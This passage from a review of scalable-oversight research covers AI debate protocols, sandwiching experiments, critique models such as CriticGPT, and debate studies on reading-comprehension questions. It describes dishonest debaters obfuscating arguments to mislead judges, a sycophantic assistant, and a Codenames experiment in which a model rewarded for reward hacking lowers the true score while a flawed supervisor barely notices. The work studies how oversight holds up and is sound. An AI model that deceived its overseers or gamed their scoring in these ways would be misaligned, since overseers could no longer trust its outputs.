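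More capable debaters would not necessarily solve this. A better Bob can settle more questions and search more steps, but with each extra round Alice has to make only two more claims, while the number of places where the flaw could be doubles. If both improve equally, Alice may gain more. A stronger model may also know more through concepts learned from data, which help it answer quickly but not find an error in an argument made of human-sized steps. In the discussion of *Debate update*, one of the researchers suggested that people might not be naturally good at obfuscation, but that models could be. An experiment in which honest debaters beat clumsy liars would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when the liars improve.

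### When is truth-telling favoured?

Even an honest debater who knows everything can also lose because time is limited. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a mathematical model based on the digit game, in which the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image. Each debater answers the question with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one true feature at a time, until each has revealed N. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that a debater chose it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

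If each debater can reveal N features and the right answer depends on no more than N, the judge reaches it, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and a statement is true only if eleven conditions hold. All eleven do hold, but the judge starts out thinking that each is extremely unlikely. The honest debater establishes ten of them while the dishonest one talks about something irrelevant, so the judge still believes that the eleventh fails and that the statement is false.

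Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of question on which debate works poorly. In one, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are present, so the judge can't tell the answer if even one feature is unrevealed. If the judge believes that most features are absent, each feature revealed to be present reverses a confident verdict. In the other, the dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater has to use a turn explaining the solution. They also show that a question can be built so that one such objection takes many turns to answer.

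Debate favors the truth more when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the separate pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it) or subtracts a fixed amount from them. Both sides should use their strongest arguments, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. If they present their strongest arguments first, the debate can end early, because each argument limits how far the later ones can move the judge. For example, a debater who has four turns left and whose last argument moved the log-odds by 0.2 can move them by at most another 0.8.

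Kovařík and Carey derive a practical warning sign from the same model. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that measure, the four-pixel digit game looks much less reliable when the liar can switch digits, because the honest side then did far better moving second than first.

They assumed debaters who play perfectly, so their results do not cover obfuscation. But they expected that a losing debater with limited skill might complicate the game on purpose to make the outcome more random.

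### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with obfuscation by making Alice write everything down. In the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a human could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

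Alice must now write out her whole argument instead of expanding only the part that Bob challenges. If the argument has 1,024 steps, Bob goes through all of them and predicts what a human would say about each. He then points to the one that fails, so the judge still checks only one step.

The main theorem covers any computation of T steps that may consult human judgement. The honest debater needs time only slightly more than proportional to T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

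Human judges do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for judgements that vary at random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side has at least a 60% chance of winning, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance.

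This version needs an extra condition, because tiny errors in thousands of predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The final result must not change by more than K times the largest error in any single prediction. The number of human judgements then grows with the square of K, so the method saves a lot of work only when K is small.

Both proofs assume that a complete, human-checkable argument exists and is short enough to write out. A commenter on *Debate update* proposed much the same thing in 2020, and the reply was that it would work but would give up the hope of judging arguments too large to write down. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document every part of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. The proofs also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues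 admit may be too generous. The proofs leave open what happens when human judges are wrong about some of the steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that the debaters expand only in part. They no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator", and they proceed as follows:

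1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

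Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice earns a small initial reward if Bob's first estimate favours her answer. She then gains points when his new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

The obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps shows why this helps. Suppose Alice divides each claim into four, for five rounds. Bob knows that her answer is wrong, so he gives it a probability close to zero and she gets almost no initial reward. He also knows that exactly one of her first four subclaims is false but not which, so he gives each a three-in-four chance of being true. These estimates agree with his first one, so Alice gains nothing on average. When she divides one of the four, he gives each part a chance of 15 in 16, and by the last round he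 gives the final step a chance of 1,023 in 1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she usually gains 1/1,024 of a point, but once in 1,024 debates she lands on the false step and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point. Her average gain is still zero, so Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is as long as his probabilities accurately reflect his uncertainty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. The first is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward close to what she earns by being right, and he needs only a limited multiple of her computing power to do it. The bound on that multiple contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide claims into only a few subclaims at a time. The second guarantee is that an honest Alice can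 earn a positive reward against any Bob if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is *stable*.

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho \cdot \epsilon$ of being wrong, so a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose a debater claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 100, because one error is enough to overturn the conclusion. Even a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can then make the conclusion wrong every time.

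Stability matters only for the honest prover's guarantee. Without it, Bob can still defeat a false argument, but he can also defeat a true one by casting a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. This is a serious limitation, since mathematical proofs are typically chains of necessary steps. They suggest having debaters write such parts in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Such claims resemble the favourable cases that Kovařík and Carey had found.

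The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a way to train him. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, and obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power. The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong. The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined later, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

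Another response is to remove the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover convinces a verifier about computations that consult an outside source of judgement. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate used competing provers because some of the best-known theorems about single provers fail for such computations.

### Tests with language models

None of these papers reports an experiment in which language models produced obfuscated arguments or played by the new rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite debates between people, which Barnes and Christiano described, as evidence that obfuscation arises in practice. They treat the use of their protocol in training language models as an open question.

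They do suggest how to try it. One model, the prover, would propose and defend an answer, and the other, the estimator, would look for weak points and estimate probabilities, instead of both playing the same role. The estimates could come from asking a model the same question several times, or from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The estimator should also get several training updates for each update to the prover, because the theory assumes that the estimator has adapted to whatever the prover is currently doing.

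A test of obfuscation would need questions where the honest debater can tell that an answer is wrong but can't find the faulty step. An experiment that hides a text from the judge doesn't test this if the honest debater can refute the lie by quoting a sentence from the text, even if the result is good.

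## Can non-experts get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do?

In the first sandwiching experiment, non-experts sought help from a more knowledgeable model simply by talking to it, with no opponent or special rules. Other researchers gave people more specific help, such as a model that points out mistakes, and some later replaced the non-experts with models or short programs.

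### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's 2021 proposal starts from the difference between what a model can do and what it does by default. In her medical example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 produced likely continuations of the text it received, and a likely continuation of a health question is an answer from a random internet user.

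Ajeya Cotra wanted researchers to practise on tasks with no automatic measure of success. The Go program AlphaGo Zero plays better than any person, but it is a poor subject for this research because the rules of Go determine who wins, and that result is enough to train it. Health advice has to be judged by people, and the model may be capable of better advice than they can recognise.

In Cotra's version, experts first train a model with demonstrations and feedback. Non-experts then try to get the same performance from a model they supervise. People who cannot code might supervise a model that writes short programs, and people who speak only English might supervise translations from French. They could train other models to explain technical terms, divide the problem among many people, or ask the model to explain itself in simpler words.

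Cotra expected the lessons to carry over to systems better than every expert. If the same tools worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for them to fail when a model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Her argument covers only that small improvement, and other researchers disputed how much practice with existing models would teach about systems far better than the experts.

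A sandwiching project needs four things before it starts:

1. A trustworthy way to score the result, such as expert judgement or an answer key.
2. A model that can do better than the non-experts. Researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant training, or they can restrict how long people think or how much they read.
3. Room for improvement. Simple methods should do badly, and they should do badly because the model is not applying its ability as people want, not because it lacks the ability. Ideally, a larger model would do no better.
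4. A plan that has a reasonable chance of beating the simple methods.

It is hard to meet all four at once. One suggested project would train a model to answer questions about a long document, using people who each see only a short snippet of it. Scoring would be easy, since other people could read the whole document and check the answers. But a model trained to answer questions about short documents might do almost as well on long ones without any new method, and a larger model would probably do better still. The knowledge gap would also be artificial, as in other experiments that hide a text.

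### Four people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first test of Cotra's proposal in November 2022. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and many require specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly short stories. An educated adult can answer its questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five minutes. QuALITY later became a standard dataset for debate experiments.

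The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. Participants could ask it anything. For QuALITY, the story was already in the chat, but the model did not receive the question unless the participant typed it in. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's input but left it on the participant's screen, so that people could ask again without an earlier mistake influencing the model's new answer. Participants then chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25 per cent (a blind guess among four options) to certainty.

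Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because these two scored far higher alone than the others, at 84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY. Both also beat the model, so they were not the non-experts the design calls for. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves four people per task and removes the participants the assistant was least likely to help.

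The experiment simplified Cotra's design in several ways. Most importantly, participants could not retrain the model, so they ended up with a list of answers instead of a model that does the task well by itself. Bowman and colleagues argue that success would count for nearly as much, because people could use reliable answers to train the model later. An answer key also replaced the experts. Finally, participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would not have this feedback. Even with this feedback, participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

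| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

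On both tasks, a person with the model did better than either the person or the model alone. The expert figures are for groups of people, so the fairest comparison is with the participants' combined votes. By that measure, the model closed half of the gap between participants and experts on MMLU and about five sixths on QuALITY. The MMLU fraction is rough because no committee of experts took the test, and the 90 per cent is an estimate of what one would score.

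Some of the gain may have come from better prompting rather than from catching the model's mistakes. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model picked the most promising attempt, and the first model answered. On QuALITY, this alone raised its score from 59 to 67 per cent. The participants also found that it helped to ask for the reasoning step by step. Bowman and colleagues still count better prompting as progress, because sandwiching is meant for models that have knowledge they do not reliably use. But it also means the ten-point lead over the best model score does not measure how well people can detect errors.

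### Confident mistakes

On MMLU, the participants soon learned to trust most of the assistant's facts but to be wary of its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before showing it the question, to reduce the risk of being persuaded of a wrong answer. Many also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then searched the text to check that it was real.

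One law question was about a deed that limited future buyers of some farmland to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The participant asked the assistant to define the four legal terms given as answer choices, then reset the conversation and asked the full question. The assistant consistently identified the restriction as a "negative covenant", which was correct.

A similar approach failed on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked in separate conversations whether it was laissez-faire or whether it was authoritarian, and the assistant firmly said no both times. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer was authoritarian. The assistant's replies disagreed on whether authoritarian leaders came second or last, but they all ruled out the right answer. Asking a model the same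 thing several times can expose a guess, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

The assistant was also too willing to agree. It changed its position when a participant corrected it, which was useful when the participant was right, but it also tended to go along with participants' misunderstandings. A person who tests an idea by stating it to such a model may therefore only hear it repeated.

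People became much more confident with the assistant. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and the typical difference between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 6 points to 12. On QuALITY, that difference shrank from 17 points to 7, perhaps because they could check the assistant's claims against the story.

The combined votes were seriously overconfident. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 combined answers had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those 84 were right, so they included about 16 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, about 11 of the 14 errors had the highest confidence. Someone who double-checked only the answers with lower confidence would have missed most of the errors. The method of combining votes partly caused this overconfidence, because it multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had answered independently,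 when all four had consulted the same model.

The experiment supports the limited conclusion that ordinary people can get more out of a fallible but helpful model than it gives by default. Bowman and colleagues tried only plain conversation, so the experiment does not show which method of oversight works best. They called conversation a trivial baseline and hoped that others would test debate in the same way. The assistant's errors were also easier to deal with than those of a debater arguing for the wrong answer, because nobody had instructed or trained it to mislead people.

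### Critiques of summaries

A few months earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had studied a narrower form of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained language models to write *critiques*, statements of what is wrong with a given answer. An answer followed by a critique resembles the short form of debate that Irving had suggested in 2019, which consists of an answer and a single objection.

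The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, a model summarising the setting of a story about a quiet king wrote that it took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, since the king was a character from Minecraft. The researchers trained each model on human examples of both summaries and critiques, so the critic had the same knowledge as the writer.

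To test whether critiques helped, the researchers asked people to find as many faults in a summary as they could. Half of the time, people also saw eight critiques from the best model, which they could use, edit or ignore. With this help, they found about 50 per cent more faults and took only slightly longer. They found at least one fault in 78 per cent of the summaries that the model had written, compared with 54 per cent without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

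These figures could just mean that people accepted bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked human writers to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and say what it was. People found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers judged 71 per cent of the critiques from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73 per cent for unassisted readers. These results are better evidence than the raw count, though people with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

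Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, including of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found something to criticise in over 85 per cent of summaries by the weakest models, but in under 70 per cent of those by the strongest. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their summaries, which small models could not. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work.

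The researchers also tested whether a model could detect faults that it left out of its critiques. A model produced two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model picked the summary it rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, it critiqued both summaries, and people judged which critique described the more serious fault. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has information that its critiques leave out. The first method did pick better summaries, by about the same margin at every model size. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

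One harmless explanation for the gap is that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without noticing any particular mistake. But the gap could also cause trouble for debate, because an honest debater who senses that an answer is wrong but cannot say why is in much the same position as one who faces an obfuscated argument.

Saunders and colleagues point out that their task was not very hard. It took people about ten minutes, and they could read the text themselves. The critiques mostly pointed out things they had missed, usually minor omissions. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether critiques help people who could not have understood the fault on their own.

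### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic based on GPT-4 to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written for users. It competed with experienced contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each review.

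Training a critic with human ratings raises the original problem again, since the raters may not know whether an obscure complaint about some code is right or what else the critic has missed. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by planting errors:

1. A contractor takes code from ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes down what it is.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
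3. Several versions of the critic review the code, and the contractor rates their critiques, knowing where the bug is.
4. The researchers use these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who compared critiques without knowing who had written them, preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. For code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the models' critiques 63 per cent of the time. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use, although those errors were also easier for people to find, since a human rater had already noticed each one. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

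McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors scored lower mainly because they made fewer comments. The lesser reasons, in order of importance, were that they did not always know the software library in question and that some bugs were hard to spot. So the model's advantage came partly from knowledge the contractors lacked, as in sandwiching, but more from its thoroughness.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. To control this tradeoff, the researchers had the model write 28 candidate critiques of each answer and scored each one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage of code it criticised. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so the right setting depends on whether a missed bug or a false alarm does more harm.

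When contractors started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments, they often deleted some, and the resulting reviews had fewer invented bugs than those by the model alone. These reviews were also more thorough than those by contractors alone, but they caught about as many real bugs as the model did by itself. The contractors therefore mainly filtered the model's suggestions, which works only if they can tell an invented bug from a real one, and the study had no opposing model to defend the code. It also measured the quality of the reviews, not whether a person who read one would reach the right verdict on the code.

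### Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. One proposal is to have a weaker language model play the non-expert, so that testing a new method takes a few hours. For example, a small model could judge a debate about exam questions between two larger models, one of which is instructed to defend a wrong answer. A model that can read only short texts could also question one that has read a whole book.

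Using a small model as the non-expert and a large one as the expert saves time but leaves out part of the problem. Two models from the same family have no obvious conflict of goals. If the large model is better and is trying to help, the small model should copy its answers, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. Debate creates a conflict automatically, because one debater has to argue for a falsehood. With other methods, researchers would have to add the conflict themselves. One suggestion is a chess adviser that usually recommends strong moves but sometimes recommends a subtly losing one, so that a weaker player has to learn when to follow its advice.

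Another objection is that Cotra wanted people to communicate their own goals to a model, which multiple-choice questions barely require. A weak model may be a fair substitute for a person choosing between two answers, but using one gives researchers no practice in finding out what people want. The model may also make different mistakes than a person would. Researchers could use weak models to discard bad methods quickly and then test the remaining ones on people.

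One experiment used a short program as the supervisor to test whether oversight still works when a model has an incentive to cheat. In ordinary sandwiching, a good result may only mean that the model did not happen to find the supervisor's weak points. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in training by exploiting scoring errors without doing the task better.

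They based the task on the party game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a second program guesses words from a list in order of how similar they are to the clue. The list has six good words and four bad ones, and guessing stops at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed. The supervisor has to estimate this score, but the researchers gave it flaws, such as ignoring some of the bad words. They trained the model on this reward:

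$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_r)$$

Here $R_o$ is the reward from the flawed supervisor, $R_r$ is the reward a flawless supervisor would have given, and $\alpha$ sets how much the model gains from the difference. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the flawed supervisor gives two clues 4 points each. If the first clue deserves 4 and the second only 2, the model earns 4 for the first and 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 5 for the second, so it does better by fooling the supervisor.

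When the supervisor only scored the clues and ignored one of the four bad words, an $\alpha$ of 0.375 was enough to reduce the true score by about 0.65 words. The score the supervisor gave fell by only about 0.05, so it would hardly have noticed. The researchers then had the model list the words its clue was meant to suggest, which gave the supervisor a specific claim to check. This was a form of consultancy, except that the model chose its own clue. The list made cheating harder, and the true score fell by only about 0.3 even with a more negligent supervisor and an $\alpha$ of 0.75. In another version, a second model pointed out bad words that the supervisor might have missed, which also made cheating harder.

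No people took part, and the researchers designed both the supervisor's flaws and the methods that made up for them. They acknowledged that their code guaranteed some of the success. Neither method helped a biased supervisor, which misjudged how similar a bad word was to the clue. Critiques can show a supervisor what it has overlooked, but they don't help if it misreads the right evidence. The experiment also showed that a flawed supervisor can be a problem even without any reward for cheating. During longer training, the supervisor's score kept rising after the true score had levelled off.

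### Specifying software

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) returned to the situation Cotra had in mind, in which a person wants something but cannot fully specify or check it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, they studied people who describe a website in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model. A request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" leaves hundreds of decisions open, and the user may not know that they exist. If the user discovers a misunderstanding only after the model has built the site, much of the work may also have to be redone.

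Their method helps the user before any programming starts. A model divides the project into a tree of small topics and asks the user about each in turn. The user picks or ranks options instead of writing a specification, and can answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises each set of answers and adjusts the rest of the tree to fit. At the end, it writes a requirements document like one a professional would give to programmers.

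To score the result, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what the user wanted. They collected information about real websites, had language models write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as the user's hidden intention. The score is the share of these hidden requirements that the new document satisfies. The table shows the average scores for 37 websites.

| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
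|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the size of the benefit varied. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the tree's 54 per cent improvement over ordinary conversation with Gemini, where ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation at all. With Claude, the tree was only slightly better than leaving the user out. The results for ordinary conversation look less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, but the tasks are very different. Someone answering an exam question knows exactly what the question is, while these users had to convey what they wanted.

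The language model DeepSeek-R1 played the users in the table. It had access to the hidden intention and was told to act like a non-expert, but it is a capable model and may be more patient and consistent than a real customer. Another language model did the scoring in place of an expert. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated users with real interactions to check that they behaved realistically, but the main results come from an experiment in which models filled all three roles in the sandwich.

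They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. In one version, its only reward came from the simulated user, and it lost reward whenever the user answered "don't care". This version follows Cotra's rule that experts should stay out of the training. It raised the average score slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the score to 0.559, but a real non-expert would have no document listing those requirements to train with.

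Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents came closer to the intended requirements as this person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues did not report how the same person would have done in an ordinary conversation with the model, so the ten cases do not show whether the tree helps a human user more.

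## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Debate differs from the experiments discussed so far, in which the assistants and critics were meant to help, because one side is trying to mislead the judge. Four studies between 2022 and 2024 tested whether a judge can still find the right answer when the evidence is in a long text that the judge has little time, or no permission, to read. The two studies from 2022 found no benefit from debate. The two later ones did, though one found it only when the debaters were people. All four took their questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching.

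### Questions about long stories

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming a text or searching it for a keyword. They hired writers to read long texts and write ten four-choice questions about each. Two groups of readers then tried the questions. One group had 40 seconds with the text and five more seconds to choose an answer, while the other had no time limit. A question counted as hard, and earned its writer a bonus, if most of the timed readers got it wrong and most of the untimed readers got it right. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard. The majority vote of new readers who took their time was right on 89 per cent of the hard questions and 97 per cent of the others.

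Most of the texts are science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges will have read. Without the story, a judge has almost no basis for choosing an answer. The debate studies also reduced the four answers to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### One turn, then two

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers as debaters. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for the wrong answer. Each wrote at most 500 characters and attached one to three short excerpts from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers were harder to defend. The writers worked independently,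 so neither replied to the other.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who could open the whole story for only 90 seconds. Sometimes they had just the story, sometimes also both writers' excerpts, and sometimes the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. For the largest group of questions, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the excerpts and 71.7 per cent with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the other questions.

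In a pilot, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had stopped reading them after finding them misleading. This did not make them noticeably more or less accurate.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second turn, since debates normally include replies. New freelancers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers also chose better judges, keeping the more accurate half of a group of 32, and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. Each judge answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. Judges could also abstain, which the bonuses made worthwhile for anyone less than 60 per cent sure.

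The judges answered correctly 74.8 per cent of the time with only the story and the excerpts, 72.8 per cent when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless a judge was at least 75 per cent sure, the judges abstained more often, but about 13 per cent of their answers were wrong whether or not they had seen arguments.

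Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain this result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments against the best ones they could think of, and both sides averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85 per cent of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer. But they noticed that for some questions, such as those about a story's mood, both answers were partly defensible. A debate cannot easily show that an answer is wrong when it is only slightly worse than the right one.

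### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues showed judges only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, and let them think about those passages for as long as they liked. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. The researchers chose hard questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, to avoid debates that a single quotation could settle.

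A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each answer is.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities. Then each debater replies in turn.
4. The judge repeats step 3 or ends the debate, in which case the latest probabilities are the verdict.

Debaters had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotations. The software highlighted text that matched the story word for word. A dishonest debater could therefore quote a misleading passage, but an invented one would not be highlighted.

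The judge's score rewarded accurate confidence and penalised long debates:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who starts at 50 per cent and stops there scores −1. One who continues twice and ends with 90 per cent on one answer scores −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. So another round is worthwhile only if the judge is likely to learn something from it, and a confident mistake lowers the score sharply.

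The researchers compared debate with consultancy, a baseline that uses a single adviser. They ran both formats with people as the debaters or advisers, and also with GPT-4 in those roles. All the judges were people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
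| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

When the debaters and consultants were people, debate was more accurate than consultancy and took fewer rounds. Its accuracy came within 8.5 points of 92.5 per cent, which Michael and colleagues considered a rough upper limit because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

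The ten-point advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). That calculation treats every session as independent, although the same people took part in many sessions and some sessions covered the same story. The researchers also introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, so the two groups of sessions differ in more than format. They ran further checks for this effect but could control for it only partly.

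GPT-4 was a poor debater. It supplied less than half as much new quoted material per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3 per cent for people. It was even worse at deceiving judges as a consultant. They were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one, which made consultancy unusually easy to judge. The sample was also small. The two-point difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the experiment could hardly rule out a benefit from debate as large as the one for human debaters.

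### Model debaters with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues did find that debate helped when the debaters were models. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round. Debaters had 150 words per argument, and consultants had 300.

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. This method involved no further training of the model and did not directly reward the truth.

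The researchers hired 30 people as judges and kept 21 after training. They chose these 21 for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another, because selecting for accuracy would have required an answer key. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares their accuracy with a model judge's.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
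|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
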